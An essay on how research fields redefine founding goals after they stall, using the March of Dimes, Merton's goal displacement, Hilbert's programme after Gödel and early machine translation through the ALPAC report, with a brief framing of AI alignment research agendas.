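# How research communities redefine their goals after a flagship agenda stalls

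## What it means for a research field to change its goal

Research fields often begin with one large goal. The founders use it to attract students and money, and for some years most of the work aims at it directly. When progress stalls, many fields continue, usually under the same name, with a smaller or different goal. The change can be a sensible response to what researchers have learned, but it can also mean that they have stopped pursuing the original goal without anyone deciding to give it up. Sociologists described such changes in charities, political parties and government offices, and one of the charities was also a large funder of research.

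### The polio foundation after polio

President Franklin D. Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 to fight polio, and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. The foundation collected small gifts from tens of millions of Americans through 3,100 county chapters, and spent them on virus research, training for health workers and the care of polio patients. In 1951 one of its grantees, Jonas Salk, began to develop a vaccine. Baghdady and Maddock recount in *Marching to a Different Mission* (2008) that O'Connor saw early what success would mean for his organisation. He compared himself to the head of General Motors about to see his car declared obsolete, and invited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. The vaccine's 1954 field trial involved 1.8 million schoolchildren, according to the March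 of Dimes' own history. The vaccine was declared safe and effective on 12 April 1955.

Glasser looked for a new goal methodically. The polling firm Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for him in early 1954, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. He drew up 28 criteria and compared candidates that ranged from the common cold to juvenile delinquency, considering both medical need and the preferences of donors and volunteers. O'Connor doubted geriatrics partly because he thought it would not interest the chapters. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, quotes a 1954 memo in which Glasser told O'Connor that people gave out of "fantasy hope". A new programme needed the promise that research could someday, however distant, eliminate or greatly reduce the problem. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would keep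 working on polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system.

The sociologist David Sills had published a book on the foundation, *The Volunteers*, the year before. Anderson's review described it as a study of the local chapters and their members, with a closing chapter on what happens to an organisation that has fulfilled its function. Sills forecast that the foundation would adjust well because its volunteers had already made it broader than a single-purpose association. Eleven years later, in the encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* (1968), he wrote that events had confirmed his forecast, since in 1967 the foundation was still a successful health charity and was concentrating on birth defects. Sills was not a wholly detached observer, as the foundation had commissioned the research behind the book.

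He was right that the foundation would survive, but his short report of 1968 leaves out a bad decade. Contributions started falling before the trial results came in, kept falling for ten years, and did not return to their 1954 peak of more than $64 million until the 1980s. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor had promised in 1958 to keep paying for that care, but he stopped in 1960. Many volunteers still thought of themselves as members of "the Polio Foundation", and Baghdady and Maddock report that an unexpected number left as headquarters merged chapters to save money. The foundation handed its arthritis work over to a separate charity in 1964. Its 1965 campaign, which focused mainly on birth defects, brought the first rise in donations in a decade.

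Polio had not disappeared when the goal changed. The Lasker Foundation's prize citation, *Basil O'Connor*, reports an 86 percent fall in American cases, from an average of 38,700 a year in 1950–1954 to 5,500 in 1957. According to Time, new cases dropped below 1,000 by 1962. The founding goal was within reach, and the polio foundation completed its work on vaccines. But people already paralysed by polio still needed care after 1960, and the foundation no longer paid for it as it had promised.

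### After success and after failure

Sociologists call what the foundation did *goal succession*, which means that an organisation adopts a new goal after it has reached the old one or after the old one has become irrelevant. Peter Blau described the process in a 1955 study of two government agencies. He argued that an organisation that achieves its objectives looks for new ones because it still has to give its members incentives and justify its existence.

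Sills pointed out that clear success is rare. More often the world changes so that a goal becomes irrelevant or out of reach, and he compared four organisations that had faced this. The Townsend Organization campaigned during the Depression for national pensions for the aged. When the Depression ended and private pension plans spread, it turned to providing recreation for old people and selling goods to keep itself going, and its membership collapsed. The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) was founded to improve the spiritual, mental and social condition of young men. It moved away from evangelism toward sport and social activities, and opened its membership to women and non-Protestants. Sills considered the Townsend Organization a failure and the YMCA a success, but warned that four fragmentary case studies could not establish when organisations adapt well.

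He measures success mostly by the health of the organisation, meaning its size, membership and influence. The YMCA did well by that measure, though a founder who cared above all about evangelism might have disagreed. The choice of measure also matters for research, because a field can have more students, money and papers than ever while nobody in it works on the problem that brought the first students in.

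Research fields that change course after a failure are in a harder position than the polio foundation was. Anyone could check the foundation's claim to have beaten polio against the yearly case count, and once the cases were gone, nobody needed a polio vaccine programme on the old scale. After a failure, the original need remains, and the people who raised money for the old goal have a reason to describe the new one as a version of it, or as what they had meant all along. The change may also have no specific date, since a research community has no president to announce it.

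### Terms for a change of goal

A *founding goal* is the aim by which a field or agenda first justified itself to recruits and funders. A *stall* is a period in which the people working on a goal stop expecting their present methods to reach it. A missed target alone does not make a stall. In 2003 the March of Dimes, the former polio foundation, began a campaign to cut the American rate of premature birth by at least 15 percent by 2010. The rate kept climbing, and in 2008 the foundation extended the campaign to 2020. It still grades the country every year. March of Dimes (2025) gave the United States a D+ for 2024, on a scale that reserves an A for states where 7.7 percent of births or fewer are premature. The rate for 2025 was the same, 10.41 percent, and earned the same grade, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Preterm Birth Rate Holds at 10.41% as Racial Gaps Persist* (2026). The goal stayed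 public and unmet, but whether the campaign stalled depends on what its staff privately expected, which is hard to know from outside.

*Narrowing*, a neutral term here, means replacing a goal with a smaller or easier one. The foundation narrowed its programme when it gave up arthritis in 1964. *Refocusing* means changing a goal in a way that the evidence supports, while either still serving the old goal's purpose or openly giving that purpose up. The arthritis decision fits this definition fairly well. Rheumatologists had warned that two national charities would duplicate work and confuse the public, and O'Connor passed the cause to a strengthened Arthritis Foundation under William Clark, his former director of medical care.

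*Goal drift* occurs when a research community's goal changes and its original purpose is lost without anyone deciding to give it up. This meaning is unrelated to the term's use for AI agents that wander from their instructions.

Both definitions depend on "the purpose behind the old goal", which is a weakness because almost any change looks like continuity if someone describes the purpose broadly enough. The polio foundation's purpose could be described as ending polio, helping crippled children, or supporting medical research in general. In 1958 O'Connor called the foundation a "flexible force" that could take on new health problems as they arose, and he prepared for the question of whether this amounted to "a blank check to do whatever you choose". The best protection is probably to take the purpose from what founders told recruits and funders at the time, and to distrust later restatements.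 Philosophers of science, including Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan, have offered more formal ways to judge such changes.

The goal, the method, the standard of success and the name can each change separately, and the foundation changed all four. Its goal went from polio to birth defects. Its methods changed several times in pursuit of the new goal, from specialist treatment centres in the early 1960s to regional networks of intensive care for newborns after 1976. Its standard of success became more moderate. The foundation had spoken of eliminating birth defects, but in its 1972 annual report it spoke of improving the health of mothers and infants. Dron connects this mainly with the conflict over abortion, because prenatal diagnosis had by then made ending a pregnancy one way to "prevent" a birth defect. She also observes that birth defects were far harder to eliminate than a virus had been.

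A field's name is the least reliable sign of whether its goal has changed. "March of Dimes" was originally the name of a fundraising campaign against polio. The foundation added it to its official name in the 1970s, long after turning to birth defects, partly because the name carried prestige from the polio years. Research fields can likewise keep an old name for new work. Changing methods while pursuing the same goal is ordinary science, though outsiders easily mistake it for retreat. A lower standard of success is harder to notice because the name, the stated goal and even the daily work can stay the same.

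### How a means becomes an end

In a 1940 essay, revised for *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of how an organisation loses its goal. He called this displacement of goals, and *goal displacement* now covers any case in which means, or easier aims, replace an organisation's original ends. The reference entry *goals-displacement* credits Robert Michels with noticing it first, in the German Social Democratic Party.

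In Merton's account, a government office adopts rules so that it can handle thousands of cases reliably. It rewards officials for following them with promotion by seniority, pensions and salaries that rise in steps. To be safe, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work requires, as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials come to value the rules for their own sake, and in Merton's phrase "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". When a case arises that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, officials apply them anyway and defeat their purpose.

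His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship in 1927, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American ship as a member of an American expedition.

A field can change its goal without anyone being cynical. Merton thought it too easy to blame vested interests alone, and gave more weight to pride of craft, because people identify with work they have learned to do well. He added that members of the group seldom see the whole problem.

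The same can happen in research. A funder that wants a disease cured or a hard problem solved cannot wait decades to learn whether its money was well spent, so it pays for results it can count within the grant period. One such result is a better score on a *proxy task*, a measurable task chosen because success on it should indicate progress toward a larger goal. Journals publish the improved scores, and universities hire the people who achieved them. Those people later review grant applications and train students, some of whom learn the task without learning about the larger goal behind it.

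Much of that story is analogy, because Merton's evidence came from offices. When he turned to scientists in the 1957 text, he observed only that a physicist does not usually own a cyclotron, and so must work for an organisation that has one. This makes researchers dependent on institutions, but it does not show that their goals shift as a result. Merton's officials also rose by seniority and hardly competed, whereas researchers constantly compete for grants and posts. A rival who returns to the neglected problem and solves it can win a great reputation, which should discourage displacement. But if everyone competes on the same proxy task, competition will entrench it faster than pension schemes could.

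Glasser's memo on "fantasy hope" is more direct evidence because it shows the prospect of donations shaping the choice of a research goal, but it concerns only one funder. Studies of nanotechnology come closer to providing evidence about a whole field. Sills noted that later sociologists accepted that goal displacement happens but pointed out that the new goals may be better.

### Why nobody may notice

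People who care most about the old goal are often the first to leave, and there is less disagreement once they have gone. The volunteers who left the polio foundation around 1960 are one example. In *Voluntary Associations*, Huffman (1976) surveyed the 1969–1974 membership of a Dallas charity to see whether goal displacement, bureaucracy and minority rule were associated with the loss of members, and reported support for Sills's account. This was a master's thesis on a single association, and such a link doesn't show whether the change in goal caused the departures or resulted from them.

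A field can also keep its slogans while the words in them change meaning. The foundation popularised the term "birth defect", reportedly the idea of its publicist Dorothy Ducas, and applied it to more than 600 conditions, from webbed toes to fatal malformations of the brain. In the same period, a federal programme for disabled children tracked six conditions. "Prevention" at first meant vaccines, vitamins and special diets, but by the 1970s it included prenatal diagnosis and possible abortion.

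Records of an abandoned goal are often incomplete. In his 2010 history on the March of Dimes website, David Rose of the foundation's archives openly reports the missed target on premature births. Yet he describes the new mission of 1958 simply as the prevention of birth defects. He mentions neither arthritis nor the decision to stop paying for polio patients' care. The March of Dimes has archives and an archivist, but a research field usually has neither, and scientists who give up on a problem rarely publish a paper to announce it. The abandoned goal survives in old grant applications and in the memories of people who have moved on to other work.

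### AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Developers build a modern AI system by training a large neural network, adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. This creates the problem, because a system can score well for reasons nobody intended. Checking becomes harder as systems improve, since people cannot reliably judge work that is beyond them. Several research agendas have formed around the problem, each with its own founding goal. *Agent foundations* is mathematical research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems on work people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt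 to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Since 2024 alignment researchers have argued in public over whether their field has lowered its aims, and they have no measure like the yearly count of polio cases to settle the argument.

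## Hilbert's programme, from the 1920s: a goal refuted by a theorem

Mathematical logic offers an unusually clear case of a research community losing its founding goal. In 1921 David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his time, proposed a way to settle all doubts about the foundations of mathematics. Ten years later Kurt Gödel, who had at first hoped to help, published a theorem that most logicians think shows the plan cannot work. Hilbert's students and their successors pursued smaller goals in proof theory, the field he had founded to study mathematical proofs themselves.

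### The founding goal

Set theory had produced contradictions, and the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected many of the usual ways of reasoning about infinite collections. When Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl took Brouwer's side, Hilbert responded with three talks in Hamburg. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he wanted to formalise all of mathematics in axiomatic form and to prove, by "finitary" methods alone, that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. In *Die Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1928), Hilbert declared that he wanted to rid the world of foundational questions for good.

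In formalised mathematics, a statement is a string of symbols. A proof is a finite list of these strings, each either an axiom or derived from earlier strings by a fixed rule. Even a proof about infinite sets is therefore a finite object, and Hilbert saw that it could be studied without assuming anything about infinity.

Hilbert never defined "finitary" exactly, but he gave examples. He wrote numbers as rows of strokes, so one can check that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 by writing 11 in front of 111, then 111 in front of 11, and comparing the rows. The claim that some prime number lies between p + 1 and p! + 1 is finitary for a given p, because it only abbreviates a long list of cases that someone could check one by one. The claim that a number with some property exists, with no upper limit on its size, is not finitary, because the search might never end. Hilbert did allow general claims such as 1 + n =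 n + 1, as long as they mean only that the equation holds for any number someone writes down. Consistency has the same form, because it means that no list of formulas anyone writes down is a proof of 0 = 1.

In *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, Zach (2026) works through the simplest case of the method Hilbert preferred. Suppose someone claims to have derived the false formula "0 is not equal to 0" using one infinitary device, a term that stands for the least number with some property A, if any number has it. Zach first replaces the term with 0 throughout the derivation, which leaves the ordinary axioms of arithmetic true. If the special axioms that govern the term are also true, every line is true, including the last, which is absurd. If one of them is false, some particular number k has property A and 0 does not. Zach then checks the numbers from 1 to k and replaces the term with the first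 that has A. Now all the axioms are true and the same absurdity follows, so the derivation cannot exist. The argument uses only counting, simple logic and a search with a known limit.

Derivations can contain many such terms, some nested inside others, and correcting the value of one can make another wrong. A consistency proof has to show that the corrections eventually stop. Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann tried to do this in 1924 for a system of analysis, the theory behind calculus, but his proof contained an error. John von Neumann then proved the consistency of a weaker system that lacked the axiom of induction, and Ackermann devised a new procedure. In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that Ackermann and von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory. He said that only an elementary theorem remained to be proved for analysis.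 The programme had not stalled at this point, since the people working on it expected to finish soon.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel was working on the programme's main open problem when he found his results, as Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'*. He announced the first at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. Von Neumann was in the audience and soon wrote to Gödel with a corollary, the second incompleteness theorem. Gödel had already found it, and he published it in 1931.

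The theorem applies to any consistent formal system that has mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic to encode facts about its own formulas. No such system can prove the formula that expresses its own consistency.

Gödel first turned formulas into numbers. He gave the symbol f, for "successor", the number 3 and the symbol 0 the number 1, so that f0, his notation for the number one, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they have codes too, and whether a given proof proves a given formula becomes an arithmetical question about their codes. Gödel used this to build a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to the statement that the system does not prove G. If the system did prove G, it would also prove, by arithmetic on that proof's code, that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G.

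That last reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system itself, so the system proves that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. Carrying out the reasoning inside the system requires the formula for "provable" to behave as provability should. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays later stated sufficient conditions for this, and in 1939 they published the first detailed proof of the theorem that had blocked their plan.

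The theorem blocks the plan because the finitary methods in use consisted of simple arithmetic and symbol manipulation. If someone had found a finitary proof that a mathematical system was consistent, they should have been able to translate it into the system itself. The system would then prove its own consistency, which, by the theorem, only an inconsistent system can do. Even the consistency of ordinary arithmetic can't be proved this way.

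Von Neumann was lecturing in Berlin on Hilbert's consistency proofs when news of Gödel's result arrived. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who was taking the course, recalled that von Neumann dropped the subject midway and spent the remaining lectures on Gödel (reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*). Wirth (2018) reports in *A Most Interesting Draft for Hilbert and Bernays' "Grundlagen der Mathematik"* that Hilbert and Bernays withdrew a nearly finished draft of their book on the programme because results by Gödel and by the French logician Jacques Herbrand had completely changed the field.

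### Whether finitary methods could escape the theorem

In his 1931 paper, Gödel left open the possibility that some finitary proofs could not be formalised in the systems he had studied. Bernays wrote to him that January that he too regarded the matter as unsettled, whereas von Neumann was sure that any finitary argument could be formalised. By 1933 Gödel had informally convinced himself that the programme was refuted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?*. He later gave Alan Turing's definition of a formal system, published in 1937, most of the credit for showing him that his theorems were fully general. But Hilbert, in his 1934 foreword to the first volume of his book with Bernays, called it a mistake to think that Gödel's results had made his programme unworkable.

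Since about 1934 nearly all logicians have accepted that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, can formalise every method that counted as finitary before Gödel. A few have looked for another way around his result. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argued that formulas other than Gödel's can also express a system's consistency, and that the system might be able to prove one of them. Such formulas do exist, but they depend on unusual notions of provability that Hilbert would probably have rejected. No theorem can rule out methods that nobody has defined, which leaves a loophole, but attempts to use it have had to broaden the meaning of either "finitary" or "proof".

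### What Gentzen proved

Gerhard Gentzen, a young logician who worked with Bernays, wrote in a letter of February 1933 that a finitary consistency proof had not succeeded, "so that this original aim of Hilbert has not been achieved". He thought a consistency proof from some other, very evident starting point was still possible and worth having. In 1936 he published one for Peano arithmetic.

Proofs in Gentzen's tradition transform any derivation of a simple arithmetical statement, step by step, into one so elementary that it cannot end in a falsehood. As with Hilbert's method, the hard part is showing that the process ends. One way is to give each stage a weight that decreases at every step. If the weights are whole numbers and the first is n, the process can take at most n steps.

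Pairs of numbers can also serve as weights. They are ordered by their first numbers, with the second used only to break ties, so (1, 6) is lower than (2, 1). Whenever the first number falls, the second can jump to any size, so nobody can say in advance how long a descent will take. It must still end, because the first number can fall only finitely often, and so can the second between those falls. Mathematicians measure the length of such orderings with infinite numbers called ordinals. The whole numbers have length ω, and the pairs have length ω². Gentzen needed an ordering of length ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

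Each weight is still a finite string of symbols, and a mechanical rule decides which of two is lower. Gentzen's extra assumption is that no descending sequence of these weights goes on forever, meaning that induction "up to ε₀" is valid. Pohlers describes the rest of the proof as finitistic. Gentzen later showed that Peano arithmetic can prove induction up to every ordinal smaller than ε₀ but not up to ε₀ itself, so a smaller ordinal would not have been enough for the proof.

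Gentzen's result reduces doubts about Peano arithmetic's free use of "all" and "some" over infinitely many numbers to one question about a single ordering. It also measures exactly how strong Peano arithmetic is, and his successors have measured many stronger systems in the same way. But the orderings for stronger systems are more complicated, and the case for trusting them is weaker.

Logicians disagree about whether the assumption is finitary. Hämeen-Anttila (2019), in *Nominalistic Ordinals, Recursion on Higher Types, and Finitism*, reports that both Gentzen and Bernays considered it acceptable to a finitist, and the Japanese logician Gaisi Takeuti later tried to justify it on those grounds. William Tait, an American philosopher of mathematics, argued that finitary reasoning stops at ω to the power ω, far below ε₀. If Tait is right, then calling Gentzen's proof finitary keeps Hilbert's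 wording but lowers his standard, much as the polio foundation broadened what it meant by "prevention". Unlike the foundation, Gentzen stated his assumption openly, so readers could judge it.

### Relativised programmes and reverse mathematics

Hilbert had wanted to reduce all of mathematics to finitary mathematics. Later logicians, among them Georg Kreisel and Solomon Feferman, pursued a relativised programme, in which they took particular parts of mathematics and looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough to justify each, even if those assumptions went beyond the finitary. They did this by reducing one theory to another. A theory T reduces to a theory S if one can show, by finitary means, that S proves every statement of a certain kind that T proves. Gödel and Gentzen independently found an early result of this type in 1932–33, a translation showing that any contradiction in classical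 arithmetic would also produce one in the arithmetic that Brouwer's followers accepted, so anyone who trusted their arithmetic had reason to trust classical arithmetic too.

Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson did much to develop a related line of work called reverse mathematics. Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics*, defines it as the study of which axiom systems, within a standard framework, are equivalent to key theorems of ordinary mathematics. After proving a theorem from a set of axioms, mathematicians derive those axioms from the theorem, over a weaker base system, to show that they were needed. Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, gives the example of a basic theorem that certain differential equations have solutions. The textbook proof uses a lemma that requires fairly strong axioms. An attempt to show that the theorem itself required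 them failed, so logicians looked for a proof from weaker axioms. They found one, though it was much harder than the textbook's.

The weaker system in that example is called WKL₀, after weak König's lemma. According to this lemma, if a tree has infinitely many points and branches at most two ways at each point, it contains a path that never ends. The lemma gives no method for finding the path, and Brouwer's followers would object to this sort of reasoning. Mathematicians can use the lemma to prove many well-known theorems, including the theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle has a maximum.

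Friedman's theorem concerns statements of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that...", followed by a condition that a computer could check. He proved that if the infinitary system WKL₀ proves such a statement, so does primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a much more modest system that works only with functions computable by simple step-by-step rules. Logicians say that WKL₀ is *conservative* over PRA for these statements. Infinite paths may make a proof shorter or easier to find, but they add no new facts of this kind. Wilfried Sieg later gave a procedure for converting WKL₀ proofs of these statements into PRA proofs.

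Tait had argued that PRA captures exactly what Hilbert meant by finitary reasoning. Simpson accepted this and concluded that logicians had achieved a large part of Hilbert's programme. He estimated that at least 85 percent of existing mathematics could be developed in WKL₀ or in stronger systems that are conservative in the same way. He gave no count to support the figure, and it is not obvious how to make one. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, makes a more limited claim that is easier to check, that most of classical analysis can be developed in theories that are conservative over arithmetic or fragments of it.

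Tait's argument is also open to challenge. *Finitism = PRA?*, a paper on it, objects that some of Tait's conditions are his own and not reasonably faithful to Hilbert. The philosopher Charles Parsons thinks even exponentiation goes beyond what Hilbert's idea of intuition allows. On his view, PRA is already too strong, and reducing mathematics to it would not justify mathematics by finitary means. Simpson considered only the opposite worry, that Hilbert would have allowed more than PRA, and replied that a modest extension would hardly change which theorems qualify.

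### Continuing the aim or replacing it

Feferman and Simpson spoke at a symposium on Hilbert's programme in Washington in December 1985. Feferman called his work a relativised form of the programme. Simpson praised that work, and Gentzen's, as ingenious and scientifically valuable, but wrote that such developments "are not contributions to Hilbert's Program". He considered finitary reasoning essential to the programme's aim, because it has a clear physical meaning and all science depends on it. Feferman and Kreisel understood the aim more broadly, as justifying reasoning about the infinite by more restricted means, and saw finitary reasoning as one choice of means.

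Hilbert's words from the 1920s support Simpson on this point, since Hilbert insisted on finitary methods and explained why they mattered. But Hilbert also wanted to justify all of mathematics and end the argument permanently. Simpson gave up that aim and admitted that his "plodding procedure" was less sweeping than Hilbert's plan.

In *Hilbert's program and RCF*, part of a 1999 online exchange with Friedman, Simpson argued that conservation results match the "real intention" of the programme. This is a later restatement, but it is supported by Hilbert's 1928 argument that a consistency proof would yield finitary proofs of general finitary statements already proved by infinitary means. Even on this reading, Gödel's theorem rules out complete success, as Simpson had acknowledged in 1988. Friedman thought the programme might turn out to be largely refuted and yet "still carried out to a surprisingly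 large extent".

Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*, objects to the popular story that the programme ended in 1931. Hilbert's school kept working on consistency proofs for decades, and Gödel himself pursued a modified version of the programme in a 1958 paper. So the community survived and kept some of its methods, but whether it kept its goal depends on how much of the 1921 plan one counts as essential.

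### Why the change was so visible

Most research communities never receive a proof that their founding goal is impossible. When attempts fail, someone can always hope that the next one will work. Gödel's theorem ruled out a whole class of attempts at once, because Hilbert had published a goal precise enough for a theorem to apply to it. The same could happen in any field that works by proof, including mathematical work on agents.

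Several of Hilbert's successors also stated what they were abandoning. Gentzen did so in his 1933 letter, and Feferman wrote in *Hilbert's program relativized* (1988) that his own reductive aims went beyond Hilbert's. In 1994 Feferman gave a series of lectures titled "How is it that finitary proof theory became infinitary?" Rathjen, in *Relating Theories*, writes that this question still needs an answer.

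Gödel's theorem explains why logicians stopped looking for the proof Hilbert wanted, but not why most other mathematicians, who went on using infinite sets every day, stopped worrying about whether anyone had justified them. That change is harder to trace. Simpson told an audience largely of philosophers in 1985 that all mathematicians in Hilbert's time were excited about foundations, and contrasted this with the "intellectual exhaustion" of his own day.

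## Machine translation and artificial intelligence, 1949 to 2026: a goal dropped and taken up again

Research on machine translation and artificial intelligence (AI) began soon after the Second World War with the aim of making computers do work that had always required human intelligence. By the mid-1970s many funders and researchers had adopted more modest goals. Hilbert's successors had a theorem to justify changing their goals, but researchers in these two fields had only disappointing results and arguments that better ones would not come. In the 2010s and 2020s computers became able to do much of the work originally intended, using methods that some early critics and even some early defenders had dismissed.

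### Weaver's memorandum and the 1954 demonstration

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent about two hundred acquaintances a memorandum on translation by computer. In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) told a wartime story about a man who deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing it was in Turkish. Weaver wondered whether a Russian article could be treated the same way, as English in a strange code. He had suggested the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1947, but Wiener thought it premature.

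The main difficulty was that many words have several meanings. Weaver imagined reading a page through a slit in a mask. A reader who sees only the word "fast" can't tell whether it means rapid or motionless, but the meaning becomes clear if the slit also shows enough words on either side. Weaver wanted statistical studies to find out how many words were needed. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, and hoped for a process with a known rate of error. He also took encouragement from a 1943 theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on the logical powers of networks of idealised nerve cells.

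Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, believed the field needed a practical demonstration. On 7 January 1954 he and IBM gave one to reporters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with 250 dictionary items (word stems and endings), six rules and more than 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry.

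The rules used code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. In Russian, the rank of major general is *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *mayor* had code 110, which made the program check whether the word before it had code 21. *Gyeneral* did, so the program printed the two words in reverse order. Under another rule, the program translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" or "coal" depending on the ending. The program did not identify nouns or verbs, and no sentence contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Journalists preferred the sentences on subjects other than chemistry, for which the team had designed special dictionary entries.

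Dostert predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. The New York Times report, which Hutchins (1994) reproduces, mentioned "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Dostert also hoped to attract research money, and in 1956 he received a National Science Foundation grant funded by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). His enlarged group studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

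### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

By his own account, the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in June 1952. He estimated that in 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and cost about $3 million a year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he reported that many groups still considered fully automatic, high-quality translation a reasonable aim, though he thought it was unattainable.

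Bar-Hillel gave his reasons in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know immediately that "pen" means a playpen, because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. A dictionary doesn't contain this information. Widening Weaver's slit to show more of the surrounding text doesn't help either, because even the whole book makes the meaning clear only to a reader who already knows such things.

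Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why they could not give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need "a universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People also infer countless facts they have never stored. Anyone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such conclusions when a person would.

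Bar-Hillel described his argument as "an almost full-fledged demonstration", but it was much weaker than Gödel's theorem, which had ruled out a whole class of attempts. Bar-Hillel showed that existing kinds of dictionaries and rules were insufficient, and then judged that nobody would be able to supply what was missing. Masterman (1959), of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, had already replied to the pen example by arguing that machines could reach a lower standard, "reasonably idiomatic" translation, unaided. Oettinger (1963), a translation researcher at Harvard, agreed with the main lines of Bar-Hillel's critique and asked what goals were realistic.

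Bar-Hillel thought researchers could reasonably either keep pursuing full automation for what it taught them about language or choose a more modest practical aim. He expected groups that vaguely hoped to do both to waste time and money. For practical purposes, he recommended that machines work with human editors. He warned against accepting smooth output that was right about 95 percent of the time, because readers might not notice the errors. He also thought his colleagues overestimated statistics. Yet in the same survey he wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word".

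### What ALPAC measured and recommended

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three American agencies that paid for the research: the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Two of its members, Oettinger and David Hays, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

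The committee studied the demand for translation before it turned to machines. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports that translators far outnumbered the jobs available. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to edit, took an average of 109 days and cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors. The government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its translations better.

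ALPAC also drew on reading tests by the American Institutes for Research, which gave readers human translations, raw machine output and edited machine output of the same Russian documents. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human translations.

| Subject and version | Loss of accuracy | Loss of speed | Loss of comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
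| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. It printed samples from four recent systems, one of which, essentially the Georgetown system, had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". It then printed some of the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems worked on unprepared text. He also estimates that the government had spent about $12–13 million on American machine translation research, rather than the $20 million ALPAC gave for the whole area. But he accepts that the translations were poor and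 that ALPAC was right to be sceptical.

ALPAC recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, without expecting it to improve translation soon. It also recommended practical work to make human translation faster and cheaper, starting with better ways to evaluate translations. Its most encouraging example came from the West German armed forces, whose computer printed a list of the technical terms in a document with their German equivalents. Translators working without the list took on average 66 percent longer and made about 50 percent more errors.

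Some people at the Academy feared that the report would end support for computational linguistics too, so Pierce added a proposal to spend $2.5–3 million a year on it at four or five centres. He wanted large projects because work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But the decline had started earlier. Georgetown received no money after 1963, and the Harvard project ended in 1964. Projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. One of the four systems ALPAC sampled was a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force and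 later the European Commission adopted.

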